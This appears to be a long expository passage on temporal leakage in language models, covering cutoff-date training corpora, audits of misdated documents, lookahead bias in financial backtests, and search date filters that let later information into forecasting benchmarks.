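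The capture date alone would make the original paragraphs look too new, so a developer could supply both the page's stated date and its capture date, for example "stated 2017, captured 2024". The model might then learn that the text on such a page could come from any year between the two. Developers could run a small test of this on invented biographies by giving some records false dates.

### Whether edits can build a false reputation

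Edited predictions could also affect how much a model trusts their author. Suppose a columnist makes 100 forecasts, gets 50 right, and later rewrites 20 of the wrong ones to match events. The edited pages show 70 correct forecasts. If a corpus contains one copy of each article from before the edits and one from after, 120 of the 200 copies are correct, or 60%. If the developer removes near-duplicates and keeps the latest copy, the share rises to 70%.

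This matters only if a model uses a source's record to learn how far to rely on it. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence that models can do this. The researchers gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements saying which alias belonged to whom. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which stood for two sources. The statements from one source always agreed with separate questions and answers in the training data, and those from the other never did.

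The researchers then trained the model on new statements from both sources, without any questions or answers to check them against. The model's later answers relied more on statements from the source that had been right before. The difference was small but consistent, and it was larger when that source had been right more often. However, in a test that asked directly for the person behind an alias, statements with a string the model had never seen before had more effect than those from the reliable source.

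Models also respond to a source's reputation when they answer questions. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested models with prompts that attributed a wrong answer to a source and included a figure for the source's accuracy. Google's Gemma followed the wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the stated accuracy was 20%, and 58.6% of the time when it was 90%. Claude's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%, while GPT-5.4's changed little.

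The reputation a model learns for a source in training may be less accurate than a record of that source stated in a prompt. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that process images and text have learned to find some news outlets more credible than others. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models changed their answers slightly more in response to a source's popularity than to its measured reliability. When the researchers asked the models to rate each source first, the changes correlated much more strongly with the models' own ratings (0.46) than with measured reliability (0.089). A model's false rating of a source could therefore affect what the model accepts.

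Edited predictions could lead a model to overrate an author or outlet, but this is an inference, since none of these experiments used them. The effect might be too small to notice, because the model has to connect a forecast in one document with an outcome in another, and it may also train on articles that criticise the author's record. Most authors have too few edited forecasts to outweigh everything else written about them.

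### A test with twin models

Researchers could test the inference directly by training one copy of a model on original pages and another on edited versions. They could begin with invented authors, so that neither copy had prior information about their reputations, and write 50 forecasts for each author, half of them wrong. For the edited versions, they would change most of the wrong forecasts to match what happened. Both copies would also train on the same separate reports of the outcomes, so that neither had better information about the facts.

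A fair comparison would split the authors into two groups. One model would train on edited pages for group A and original pages for group B, and an otherwise identical model would train on the reverse. Each author would then appear in both conditions, which would cancel out differences between the authors' subjects or styles. The edited and original pages should be the same length, and the researchers should repeat the training with several random orders of the data.

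The researchers would then show both models new claims under each author's name and ask how likely the claims were to be true. If p₁ is the probability from the model that saw the author's edited pages and p₀ the probability from its twin, the effect for one claim is:

ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

If the first model answers 60% and its twin 55%, the effect in log-odds is 0.405 − 0.201, or about 0.20. An average effect clearly above zero would show that the edits had raised the models' trust in the authors. The researchers could also ask the models what each author had expected before the outcome, to measure how much the edits had damaged the models' ability to reconstruct those expectations, separately from any change in trust.

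The researchers should vary the share of edited forecasts, say from 5% to 50%, because an effect that appears only at 50% would matter little for most real authors. They could then repeat the test with real pages that an archive saved both before and after an edit. That test would be more realistic but harder to interpret, since the model may already have trained on both versions.

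## Training models only on text from before a fixed date

A model that has learned an outcome can't reliably ignore it on request. Several research groups have therefore chosen a date, discarded every document from after it and trained new models from scratch on the rest. If the filtering were perfect, these models could correctly answer questions about later events only by inference or luck.

Selecting text from before a fixed date requires knowing how old each document is, and a web page silently edited after that date can be included by mistake if it still shows its original date. Printed books raise a similar problem, since a library may hold an 1890 novel in a 1960 edition with a new introduction and footnotes.

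### Yearly models of recent text

*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes two families of small models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, with a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. ChronoGPT has 124 million parameters and predicts the next token. ChronoBERT has 149 million and fills in missing words from the text on both sides, which makes it better suited to classifying text than to writing it. The researchers trained the 1999 versions on 7 billion tokens of web pages, news and scientific papers with publication dates before 2000. For each later year, they continued training the previous version on text from that year, adding 65 billion tokens in all.

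*DatedGPT* describes twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each was trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages from Common Crawl.

The training text for ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT is selected by publication date, and the text for DatedGPT by the year it was captured. The Chrono models' data includes Common Crawl pages from 2013 on, so silent edits could introduce news from after the cutoff into the training data for model versions from those years. DatedGPT's filter prevents this, but it puts many old pages in later years' training sets. *DatedGPT* accepts this because the filter is meant only to keep newer text out.

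To check for leaks, He and colleagues had each ChronoBERT version fill in the name of the president inaugurated after a given election. No version named a president whose first term began after its training text ended. The 2020 version answered "Trump" for the 2024 election, which the researchers attributed to a tendency to name recent or famous presidents.

Some of these failures are weak evidence that the training data contained no later text. The 1999 version answered "Roosevelt" for the 1992 election as well as for those of 2000 and 2008, so it couldn't name the president in office when its data ended. It might have failed on the later elections even if it had trained on a few pages from 2005.

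A follow-up paper, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025), reports a more convincing test. Versions of ChronoGPT completed sentences about six world-famous events, including the Enron scandal, the SARS outbreak and the release of ChatGPT. They were right in 76 of the 80 cases where the event came before the model's cutoff and in none of the 76 where it came after. Because the models knew the earlier events, their ignorance of the later ones is stronger evidence that no later text leaked into their training data. He, Lv and colleagues acknowledge that digitised print with a wrong timestamp could still bring in later information. The test would also miss a leaked sentence about something obscure, such as a local bridge, because it covers only famous events.

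Kakhbod and Li (2025), in *NoLBERT*, trained their model only on text from 1976 to 1995. They set the early limit because words change meaning over time and older text would blur those meanings. To check the later limit, they used 20 words with a newer sense. One pair of sentences contrasted a token of gratitude with a "governance token", a kind of digital voting share. When the word was hidden, the model gave it a much higher probability where the older sense was meant. This shows that the language of the corpus belongs to the right period overall, but a few misdated documents would hardly change the average result.

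### Two measurements of lookahead bias

Financial researchers use the term "lookahead bias" for temporal leakage in a backtest. Both projects measured it by forecasting the next day's share returns from news headlines, but reached different conclusions.

He and colleagues used ChronoBERT to turn each company's headlines into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They fitted a separate regression, using only earlier months, to find which embeddings tended to come before rises and falls in share price. They then simulated buying the 10% of shares with the best forecasts and betting against the 10% with the worst. The *DatedGPT* researchers instead asked their model whether each headline was good, bad or neutral for the company's share price, then simulated buying the "good" shares and betting against the "bad" ones.

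In both studies, the model with a cutoff was from the year before the headlines. The table gives each strategy's Sharpe ratio, which is its average return divided by the variability of its returns.

| | He and colleagues | *DatedGPT* |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines | January 2008 to July 2023 | 2014 to 2024 |
| Source of the forecast | Regression on embeddings | The model's direct answer |
| Model that had seen later text | Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters | The 2024 version of DatedGPT |
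| Sharpe ratio with a cutoff | 4.80 (ChronoBERT) | 3.20 |
| Sharpe ratio with later text | 4.90 | 3.65 |
| Verdict | Bias is modest | Significant premium of 26.4 basis points |

Llama 3.1 was trained on later text than ChronoBERT and has more than 50 times as many parameters, but it performed only slightly better, and the difference was not statistically significant. This supports the conclusion that the bias is modest for this method. ChronoGPT performed significantly worse than Llama, with a ratio of 4.48, but it is also weaker than ChronoBERT at classifying text.

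The method itself may limit the bias. A regression fitted to earlier months can't easily use what a model has memorized about one company in one later week, but that information can affect the model's answer to a direct question. The regression can also make up for some of a small model's weaknesses, as He and colleagues point out.

The premium of 26.4 basis points (0.264%) needs careful reading, because it is not the extra return from using the later model. Let E be the earlier model's verdict on a headline and L the later model's, each coded as 1, 0 or −1. The *DatedGPT* researchers estimated:

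next-day return = β₁E + β₂(L − E) + other terms

The premium, β₂ times the standard deviation of L − E, measures how much the two models' disagreements add to a forecast that already uses the earlier model. A direct comparison shows a smaller gap. A one-standard-deviation rise in the verdict was associated with a return 28.3 basis points higher for the earlier models and 33.0 basis points higher for the 2024 version.

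β₂ can also be positive when neither model has seen what happened next. Suppose both models read the tone of headlines imperfectly, with independent errors of the same size. The best forecast then gives the two verdicts equal weight b, because combining them partly cancels the errors. Since bE + bL equals 2bE + b(L − E), β₂ equals b, which is positive.

*DatedGPT* argues that better data is unlikely to explain the gain, because every version trained on a similar amount of text. The gain could still come from consulting a second model. Repeating the calculation with two models that both predate the headlines would help test this. If the premium stayed near 26 basis points, hindsight could not be its cause.

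The rise in the Sharpe ratio from 3.20 to 3.65 is therefore the better measure of the bias. It suggests that hindsight raised the ratio by at most about 14% in this test, because some of the rise may come from the later version's slightly better general ability. So the two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest.

He and colleagues also tried direct questions in their follow-up. ChronoGPT achieved a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 for a Qwen model and 1.76 for a Llama model with about twice as many parameters. The researchers conclude that at least 54% of the apparent ability to predict returns remains without leakage. It is hard to tell from these models how much of the rest is leakage, because they differ in ability as well as in training data. A smaller Llama model scored only 0.38, even though it was trained on later text.

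### A model that stops in 1930

Historical cutoffs give researchers decades of later events to test a model on. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford present talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. They chose this cutoff because works up to the end of 1930 were in the public domain in the United States.

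The model nevertheless produced facts about later events. When asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed several of his New Deal laws. It made mistakes, such as ending his presidency in 1937. It also gave some details of the Second World War, the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues write that such facts can enter a corpus of old text when a modern document has the wrong date in its metadata or an old document contains a later introduction or footnote.

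They had tried to catch modern documents and modern additions to older ones with an anachronism classifier based on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. A run such as "the Second World War" is common in modern text and rare in text from before 1931, so a document with many such runs is probably modern or contains modern additions. The classifier worked on whole documents, which makes later introductions hard to handle. If a 100,000-word novel has a 1,000-word introduction from 1960, 99% of the words are old, and the filter must either keep the introduction or discard the whole novel.

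Judging each paragraph separately would keep the novel, but a short passage offers fewer clues about its date. An introduction that discusses only the novelist's childhood might contain no modern phrases. Levine and colleagues say they are developing more advanced classifiers.

They also measured talkie's surprisal, in bits per byte, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. So the cutoff had an effect, even though the model had learned about Roosevelt's presidency. An average over thousands of events can rise as expected even when some later information has leaked into the training data.

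Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. In late June, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face contained only 13-billion-parameter models: the original, a version tuned for conversation and a twin trained on modern web pages. No larger talkie model appears to have come out since.

### A model that stops in 1913

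TypewriterLM has an earlier cutoff and a smaller corpus. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes how its 7.24 billion parameters were trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's libraries. Luo and colleagues used rules to delete publishers' and editors' details, along with text that libraries and software had added to the old documents, such as ownership stamps, catalogue numbers, donors' names and web addresses. Models can reproduce these additions. Luo and colleagues note that an earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still produced the words "Digitized by Google".

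Researchers tested the cutoff on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. One test measured surprise, or how poorly a model predicted a description of each event together with its year. For the historical models, surprise began to rise shortly before their cutoffs and stayed higher afterwards. Surprise stayed roughly flat for Llama 3.1, which was presumably trained on text about events from the whole period.

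In the recall test, models had to explain an event and identify when it happened. The test used 1,744 events that a modern Gemini model could explain and date correctly, and the same Gemini model graded the answers. The strict standard required the right year and some correct information beyond what was in the question. The relaxed standard didn't require the year.

| Model tuned to follow instructions | Events before the cutoff, strict | Before, relaxed | Events after the cutoff, strict | After, relaxed |
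|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger instruction set | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| TypewriterLM, smaller instruction set | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The low figures for later events are only weak evidence that the corpus is clean. TypewriterLM gave a strictly correct answer for only 6.2% of the events it was supposed to know about, so it would probably fail to recall most leaked events too. The strict test also found no leaks in talkie, although that model could name Roosevelt's laws. An answer that does show later knowledge is still good evidence of a leak.

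Luo and colleagues traced two leaked answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to their likely sources. The main date in the Harvard data is the year of printing for a book, but for a journal it can be the year the series began. A volume from the 1960s could therefore have a correct catalogue entry and still pass the filter if its journal had started before 1913.

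### How one audit worked

*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) gives the fullest account of how to look for such documents. Its corpus contains about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. Most come from scanned periodicals in the Internet Archive, and a small part comes from Wolne Lektury, a Polish online library of transcribed literature. Kocur started with 298,102 files that the two sources' catalogues dated to that period, and checked them before training any models.

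The audit began with a list of modern words. This automates the event rule, since a document that mentions the Gestapo must have been written after the Gestapo was founded. But many words that seem modern are older. Kocur read the candidates in context and found that "Stalin" appeared as a surname in the press of 1914, and that the Polish words for tank, airfield and aeroplane were already in use by 1918. Even the phrase "Polish People's Republic", later the name of the communist state, appeared in political agitation of 1905–07. Kocur removed such terms from the list, leaving words like "Hitler", "Gestapo" and "kolkhoz", along with copyright notices and book numbers that only later publishers used.

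Spelling provided supporting evidence. Rules adopted in 1918 made *-cja* the standard ending for words such as *komisja* (commission), which many earlier writers spelled *komisya*. Both forms were in print long before then, and usage varied between periodicals. In the city then called Lwów, one newspaper used *-cja* 5% of the time and another 98%. Kocur therefore never excluded a document for its spelling alone, but used the share of later spellings to decide how much weight to give other clues.

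| Evidence | Rule for exclusion | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Strong modern words, such as "Gestapo" | Always | 450 |
| Publishers' notices, such as copyright lines | Always | 900 |
| Less reliable signs, such as "komputer" or web addresses | If at least 50% of the counted spellings are the later form | 1,532 |
| Phrases giving a year after 1918 | Two such years and at least 80% later spellings, or three years and at least 20% | 525 |
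| Wolne Lektury's catalogue | If it assigns the work to the interwar period, plus a few cases checked by hand | 277 |
| Internet Archive lending scans | Always | 13 |
| Hand review | Individual written reasons | 33 |

Some documents appear in several rows. With 418 duplicates, the exclusions came to 3,733 documents, or 2.47% of the collection's bytes.

The rule for years is cautious because years after the cutoff are common in old print. A report from 1908 describes a loan with repayments until 1968, and a humorous piece from 1905 is set in 1953. Scanning errors create others. In an old encyclopedia, the software misread "1289" as "1989". Kocur kept 249 documents that mentioned three or more later years but had few later spellings, and published a list of them for others to review.

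A modern book that avoids modern words would pass all these tests, so Kocur also checked where files came from. For the 3,978 Internet Archive documents from outside the Polish digital libraries, Kocur looked up the archive's own records. Thirteen were scans from its lending collections, which hold modern editions still in copyright. The date field had flagged none of them. Another 27 were user uploads with no rights statement. Kocur kept these because their content passed the tests, although they could still include later text.

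After settling the rules, Kocur read documents that had barely passed them and found 32 empty files and one real leak, a pamphlet about negotiations in the spring of 1920. The pamphlet mentioned two later years, but only 68% of its counted spellings were the later form, below the 80% needed to reject it. Hand review can catch a document that a fixed threshold misses, but only if the reviewer chooses to read it.

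"Hitler" appeared in 331 documents before the audit and in none afterwards. The software automatically excluded any document containing the word, so the zero only confirms that the rule was applied. A fairer measure is the number of phrases giving years from the 1920s to the 1950s, which fell by 46% to 72% depending on the decade. Kocur judged from reading that most of the remaining phrases were scanning errors or references to the future. An earlier cleaning step had deleted lines with few alphabetic words, and with them 47% of all four-digit numbers between 1919 and 2029. This may have removed dates that would have shown that a document was modern, while leaving its prose.

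The largest known leak came from the carefully transcribed texts. Wolne Lektury classifies works by literary period, which doesn't show when a translation was made. After training the models, Kocur checked the library's records again and found 90 documents that were certainly from after the cutoff, including 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. These documents make up 0.04% of the corpus by bytes. Counting every translation or original work by someone who lived past 1918 raises the figure to 0.38%, an upper limit for this source. Neither figure covers undetected leaks among the scanned documents, which make up more than 99% of the corpus.

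Kocur then tested the models themselves. The largest, with 349 million parameters, needed 3.95 bits per byte to predict modern terms and 0.89 to predict period terms. Bielik, a modern Polish model, needed 1.26 for the modern terms and 1.39 for the period terms. The modern terms had also served as filters, so Kocur repeated the test with words the audit had not searched for, such as "penicillin" and "helicopter", and got almost the same result. When asked about the fall of the Berlin Wall, the model described a building that collapsed in 1896 and killed a crown prince.

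Vocabulary tests of this kind are less good at detecting modern ideas expressed in old words. The Polish phrase for "second world war" scored only 0.73 bits per byte under the model, because each of its words was ordinary in 1900. The museum's sentence about the east pier, which contains no modern word or date, would have passed both the audit and the test.

### Modern text in later training stages

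After the main training, a model can only continue text. Developers usually use examples of instructions and good responses to teach it to answer questions, and then often train it further on ratings of its answers. Present-day people or AI systems produce most of this material, so it can introduce what the cutoff kept out. All four projects that built conversational models relied on a modern model at some point.

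| Model | Source of the examples | Work done by a modern model |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT-Instruct | More than 425,000 existing examples, including some from GPT-3 | GPT-4.1 removed those that needed knowledge from after 1999 |
| DatedGPT | About 60,000 examples per year, drawn from that year's web pages | DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote them |
| TypewriterLM | Passages from before 1913 | Claude Opus wrote the instructions for the first 1,000 examples |
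| talkie | Etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books, then artificial prompts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its answers, and Claude Opus 4.6 held conversations with it |

For ChronoGPT, He and colleagues kept an example only if GPT-4.1 classified it, with the highest possible confidence, as needing no later knowledge. They acknowledge that the filter can make mistakes. They also used the same pre-2000 set for every yearly version, which may have made each version worse at handling the language of its own time.

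DatedGPT and TypewriterLM use a stricter rule. Every word of a response must appear in the source passage or on a short list of function words such as "the" and "this", and a program rejects responses that break the rule. Luo and colleagues' version also requires any number to come from the passage, but allows small changes such as different word endings and repaired scanning errors. DatedGPT applies the rule to questions as well as answers.

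The rule keeps out new words but not every new claim. Suppose an old passage says that a bridge has an east pier and a west pier and that engineers expect the west pier to fail first. A modern model that had read about the bridge's later closure could write that the east pier will fail first, using only words from the passage. *DatedGPT* therefore goes too far in concluding that the accepted examples contain no information from outside the source document. Checking that each answer follows from its passage would catch many such claims, though a modern model would probably have to do the checking.

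Luo and colleagues reduced the modern model's role in their larger set of 287,860 examples by having a version of TypewriterLM write the instructions, but an AI judge still chose which ones to keep. This selection can make the set reflect modern taste even when every word is old, because the judge favours answers organised and phrased in familiar ways.

The effect was visible in talkie. Its average rating from Claude Sonnet 4.6 for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 during training, but an earlier 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles, the numbered lists typical of modern web articles, after this stage. Levine and colleagues hope to use their historical models as judges instead. Researchers who don't need conversation for a backtest can avoid the problem by using the model from before this stage and measuring the probabilities it gives to possible outcomes.

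### Less text and weaker models

The earlier the cutoff, the less text there is to train on. The 1999 version of ChronoBERT was trained on the same 7 billion tokens more than 70 times. Even talkie's 260 billion tokens are less than a twentieth of the 5.9 trillion used for Olmo 3. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model similar in ability to the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far less capable than the models of 2026.

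Old print also has to go through character-recognition software, which makes mistakes. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, training on text from conventional software was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI systems read scans more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts into the transcription, so a correctly dated page from 1890 can contain text from the 2020s. The team is building its own recognition system for historical print.

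Kocur's sample shows that the number of wrong letters can be misleading. In 11 of 20 scanned passages, only 0.68% of the characters were wrong. The other nine could not be corrected, often because the software had mixed lines from neighbouring columns. A model trained on pages with mixed lines is trained on real period words in the wrong order.

The resulting models are weak by current standards. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings to a short passage, TypewriterLM scored 36.1% and talkie 49.8%, according to Luo and colleagues. Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, scored 65.9%. Part of the gap comes from the test's modern style. When the researchers rewrote suitable questions in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Similarly, removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the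 gap between talkie and its modern twin on knowledge tests.

Models with more recent cutoffs lose less quality for their size. The 2024 version of DatedGPT averaged 41.8% on seven standard tests, compared with 41.1% for SmolLM, a somewhat larger model without yearly cutoffs. The 2013 version averaged 39.4%. The bigger drawback is having to repeat the training for each year, which takes about 2,000 hours on a high-end graphics chip each time. Training twelve frontier-sized models this way would be far more expensive.

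Historical models also reproduce the prejudices of their sources. Kocur's models produced antisemitic passages when given a period phrase about Jews in Galicia, and Kocur advises against offering the models to the public without a filter and a clear explanation. Removing such material from the corpus would make the models safer to use but a less accurate record of what people wrote at the time.

Whether a cutoff is worth the loss of ability depends on the task. Kakhbod and Li recommend models with a cutoff for predicting things that the given text doesn't state, such as how share prices will react to a company's announcement. For summarising or classifying a document under precise instructions, they prefer a large modern model, because the answer is mostly in the document and later knowledge is less likely to affect it.

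## Forecasting tests that search the web for old pages

Models trained only on old text are too weak for many forecasting tests. Researchers more often take a current model, ask it about events from after its training cutoff so it can't remember the outcomes, and let it search the web for evidence. They then have to keep later information out of the search results, and many rely on a search engine's date filter for this.

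### What a date filter checks

In a backtest with search, the forecasting system queries a search engine, asking only for pages from before the as-of date, which is often the day the question opened. It then reads the results and gives a probability.

The filter can let through pages that contain later information, because filtering and downloading are separate steps. The search engine compares the as-of date with the date it has on record for the page, and the system then downloads the current version from the publisher's server. Suppose a researcher asks, as of March 2022, whether the town will close the bridge before 2024. The museum's page passes the filter because of its 2017 date, and the system downloads a version that includes the bridge's closure in June 2023.

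### An audit of two search engines

El Lahib and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 393 Metaculus tournament questions that resolved between 2021 and 2025, and used the day each question opened as its as-of date. A language model wrote 10 to 20 queries per question. The researchers ran the queries through Google's "before:" filter and DuckDuckGo's date-range filter, and downloaded about 100 different pages per question from each. They collected 38,879 pages through Google and 34,454 through DuckDuckGo, which gave usable results for 389 of the questions.

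They rated each page from 0 to 4 by how much its later information would help a forecaster. A page scores 0 if its later information is absent or irrelevant, such as a 2024 copyright line. Their instructions illustrate the other scores with an invented question about whether two countries will ratify a treaty by 2024. News that the treaty's secretariat has renamed a committee scores 1, and a vague sign that one country supports the treaty's principles scores 2. A ratification bill in that country's parliament scores 3, and a page that settles the whole question scores 4.

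OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B rated the pages using the question and its true outcome. To check the ratings, two people labelled 134 pages and settled disagreements by discussion. The model gave the same score as the people on 76.1% of these pages, counting 0 and 1 as the same, and most of its errors were by one level. For pages that reveal the answer, its F1 score was 0.82 out of 1. The real agreement may be a little lower, because the researchers also used the labelled pages to refine the model's instructions. The model received only selected passages from very long pages, so it may have missed some leaks.

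Later information appeared in 33.2% of the pages from Google and 34.5% of those from DuckDuckGo. These figures include pages where the later information was harmless, so the results by question are more informative.

| Worst page found for the question | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| On the topic, or worse (score 1 to 4) | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| At least a weak hint (2 to 4) | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| At least a major clue (3 or 4) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
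| The answer itself (4) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

These rates are high partly because the researchers downloaded so many pages, 99 per question. If leaks were scattered at random, about one revealing page in 190 would be enough for 41% of questions to have at least one. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would make the true share of revealing pages higher. A system that reads ten pages per question would retrieve a revealing page less often, unless the search engine ranks such pages near the top.

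Older as-of dates leaked more. For questions that opened in 2021 or 2022, between 46% and 48% of pages contained later information. For 2023 questions, the share was 34.5% on Google and 31.4% on DuckDuckGo, and for 2025 questions it was about 27% on both. (The sample had no questions from 2024.) El Lahib and colleagues attribute this to older pages having had more time to pick up new material. More than half of the Google pages belong to questions from 2025, so the overall figure of a third understates the problem for a backtest set in 2021.

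### Four routes for later information

The audit describes four ways in which later information got past the filters, each with an example.

The first is an updated page. A question opened in November 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. The filter let through the Center for Strategic and International Studies' regularly updated list of launches, which by then included some from 2023.

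Boxes of related stories can also reveal the answer. For the same question, the search returned a 2016 article whose main text contained nothing new, but a snippet beside it was about a launch in December 2023. No one had edited the article, and a program that extracted only the main text would have removed the leak.

Wrong dates are harder to handle because they also make a second check fail. The Council on Foreign Relations' tracker of candidates in the 2020 US election gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned Finland's entry into NATO. A search returned it for a question from November 2021 on whether another country would join NATO before 2024.

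Finally, a page can reveal an answer by what it leaves out. A question from October 2021 asked whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The search returned a detailed CNN timeline of US-Iran conflict from 1951 to 2025, which mentioned no such war. A model could reasonably infer that none had happened. The page's address contains "2025/06", which suggests that CNN published it in June 2025, more than three years after the as-of date. Such pages can score at most 3 on the rating scale, because an omission doesn't fully prove the answer.

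A filter that looks for statements about later events could catch the missile list, the snippet and the mention of Finland. An absence from the timeline would be harder to catch, especially if the timeline gave no end date. Using only authentic copies of pages from before the as-of date would solve all four problems, but it would leave no copy of the CNN timeline.

### How much the leaks improved forecasts

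El Lahib and colleagues then gave GPT-OSS-120B different sets of the Google pages and asked it to forecast. They used the 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after the model's training cutoff, and for which the search had found at least one page revealing the answer.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
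| No later information | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Weak hints, major clues and answers (scores 2 to 4) | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Major clues and answers (3 and 4) | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Answers only (4) | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

With clean pages, the model did about as well as it would have by answering 50% every time. Fewer than five leaking pages cut its mean score by more than half (lower is better). The median of 0.014 with leaking pages means that on a typical question the model gave what happened a probability of about 88%, compared with 68% with clean pages. The mean is much higher than the median because the model still got some questions badly wrong. The researchers suggest that major clues helped the model interpret the revealing pages, which would explain why its mean score was slightly worse with the answers alone.

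The drop from 0.242 to 0.108 was measured on 93 questions that all had a page with the answer, so it doesn't show the effect on an average backtest. If scores fell this much on the 41% of questions with such a page and stayed the same on the rest, the average score would fall by about 0.055. The true effect could be larger, since many other questions had pages with major clues. It could also be smaller, because the experiment gave the model only the leaking pages, and a real search would mix them with dozens of clean ones.

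The same model both rated the pages and made the forecasts. If it misread a page as revealing the answer, it probably misread it the same way when forecasting. El Lahib and colleagues recommend using a different model for each job.

### Old pages in a new order

The audit confirmed a 2025 warning by Paleka and colleagues, which was based on a few examples. They also described a subtler leak, which the audit did not measure. Even if every page a search returns is authentic and old, the search engine selects and ranks the pages using present-day information.

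For example, a search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returned an article near the top on how the Electoral College works. A reader in 2019 would have had little reason to connect it with that date, but a mob attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 while Congress was counting the electoral votes. Similarly, a search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. Even when the text on such pages is entirely old, a forecaster can use their ranking to work out which topics to look into.

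Paleka and colleagues present these cases as strong suspicions, because nobody can rerun Google's 2018 search engine to see how it ranked the same pages. They suggest using a search method that doesn't depend on later knowledge, such as simple keyword matching, or one that uses an older language model. They accept that such methods may find much less of the useful evidence.

They also point out a drawback of discarding every page that contains later information. Suppose the local newspaper's page said in 2022 that the bridge repairs were going well, and the newspaper later updated the page to report the closure. A filter removes the whole page, including the old reassurance that would have misled a forecaster at the time. The remaining evidence makes the closure look easier to foresee than it was.

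In some backtests, a model can deduce the answer without any web page. If a researcher in 2025 tests a model on a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, the answer must be no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have reached that age. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, allowed this kind of deduction. Researchers can avoid this problem by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

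### Copies made before the outcome

Researchers can avoid live pages altogether by saving a collection of pages in advance. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) paired hundreds of resolved questions with tens of thousands of saved pages each. The forecasting system searches these pages through RetroSearch, a tool that Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) had built for *Deep Research Bench* to test research agents on a web that doesn't change. The third edition of *Bench to the Future* has 1,907 questions. FutureSearch, the company that makes the benchmark, says in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) that it crawls the pages before each question resolves.

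That timing prevents most silent edits from revealing outcomes. A saved copy of a 2023 article may include a sentence that its publisher added in 2025, but that sentence can't reveal an outcome that was still in the future when the crawler saved the page.

A smaller gap can remain between the simulated date of the forecast and the date of the crawl, since some questions in the third edition ask for forecasts 60 days ahead. FutureSearch's server blocks any document from after the simulated date. This closes the gap if the server checks capture dates, but if it checks stated dates, a page edited during those 60 days could still get through. Such a page might contain a newer opinion poll, but not the election result.

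The ranking problem is harder to solve. In the second edition, RetroSearch sent each query to live Google search and then removed results that weren't in the saved collection, according to *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026). Pages that became prominent because of the outcome could therefore rise to the top, as the developers acknowledge. The same query can also return different results from one run to the next.

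Wildman and colleagues found that forecasts made in this environment were comparable to forecasts made with the internet on questions that were still open, which suggests that the remaining leaks are small. FutureSearch adds that the two methods rank forecasting systems similarly. This is weaker evidence that the leaks are small, because the rankings could be similar even if leaks improved every system's score by the same amount.

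### A fixed collection of Reddit posts

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive of the discussion site Reddit instead of web pages. The archive contains about 221,000 posts and 18.1 million comments from 20 forums, written between January 2024 and January 2026. The questions come from the betting site Polymarket. For each question, the system can read only posts and comments created before the as-of date, and the database enforces this limit on every request.

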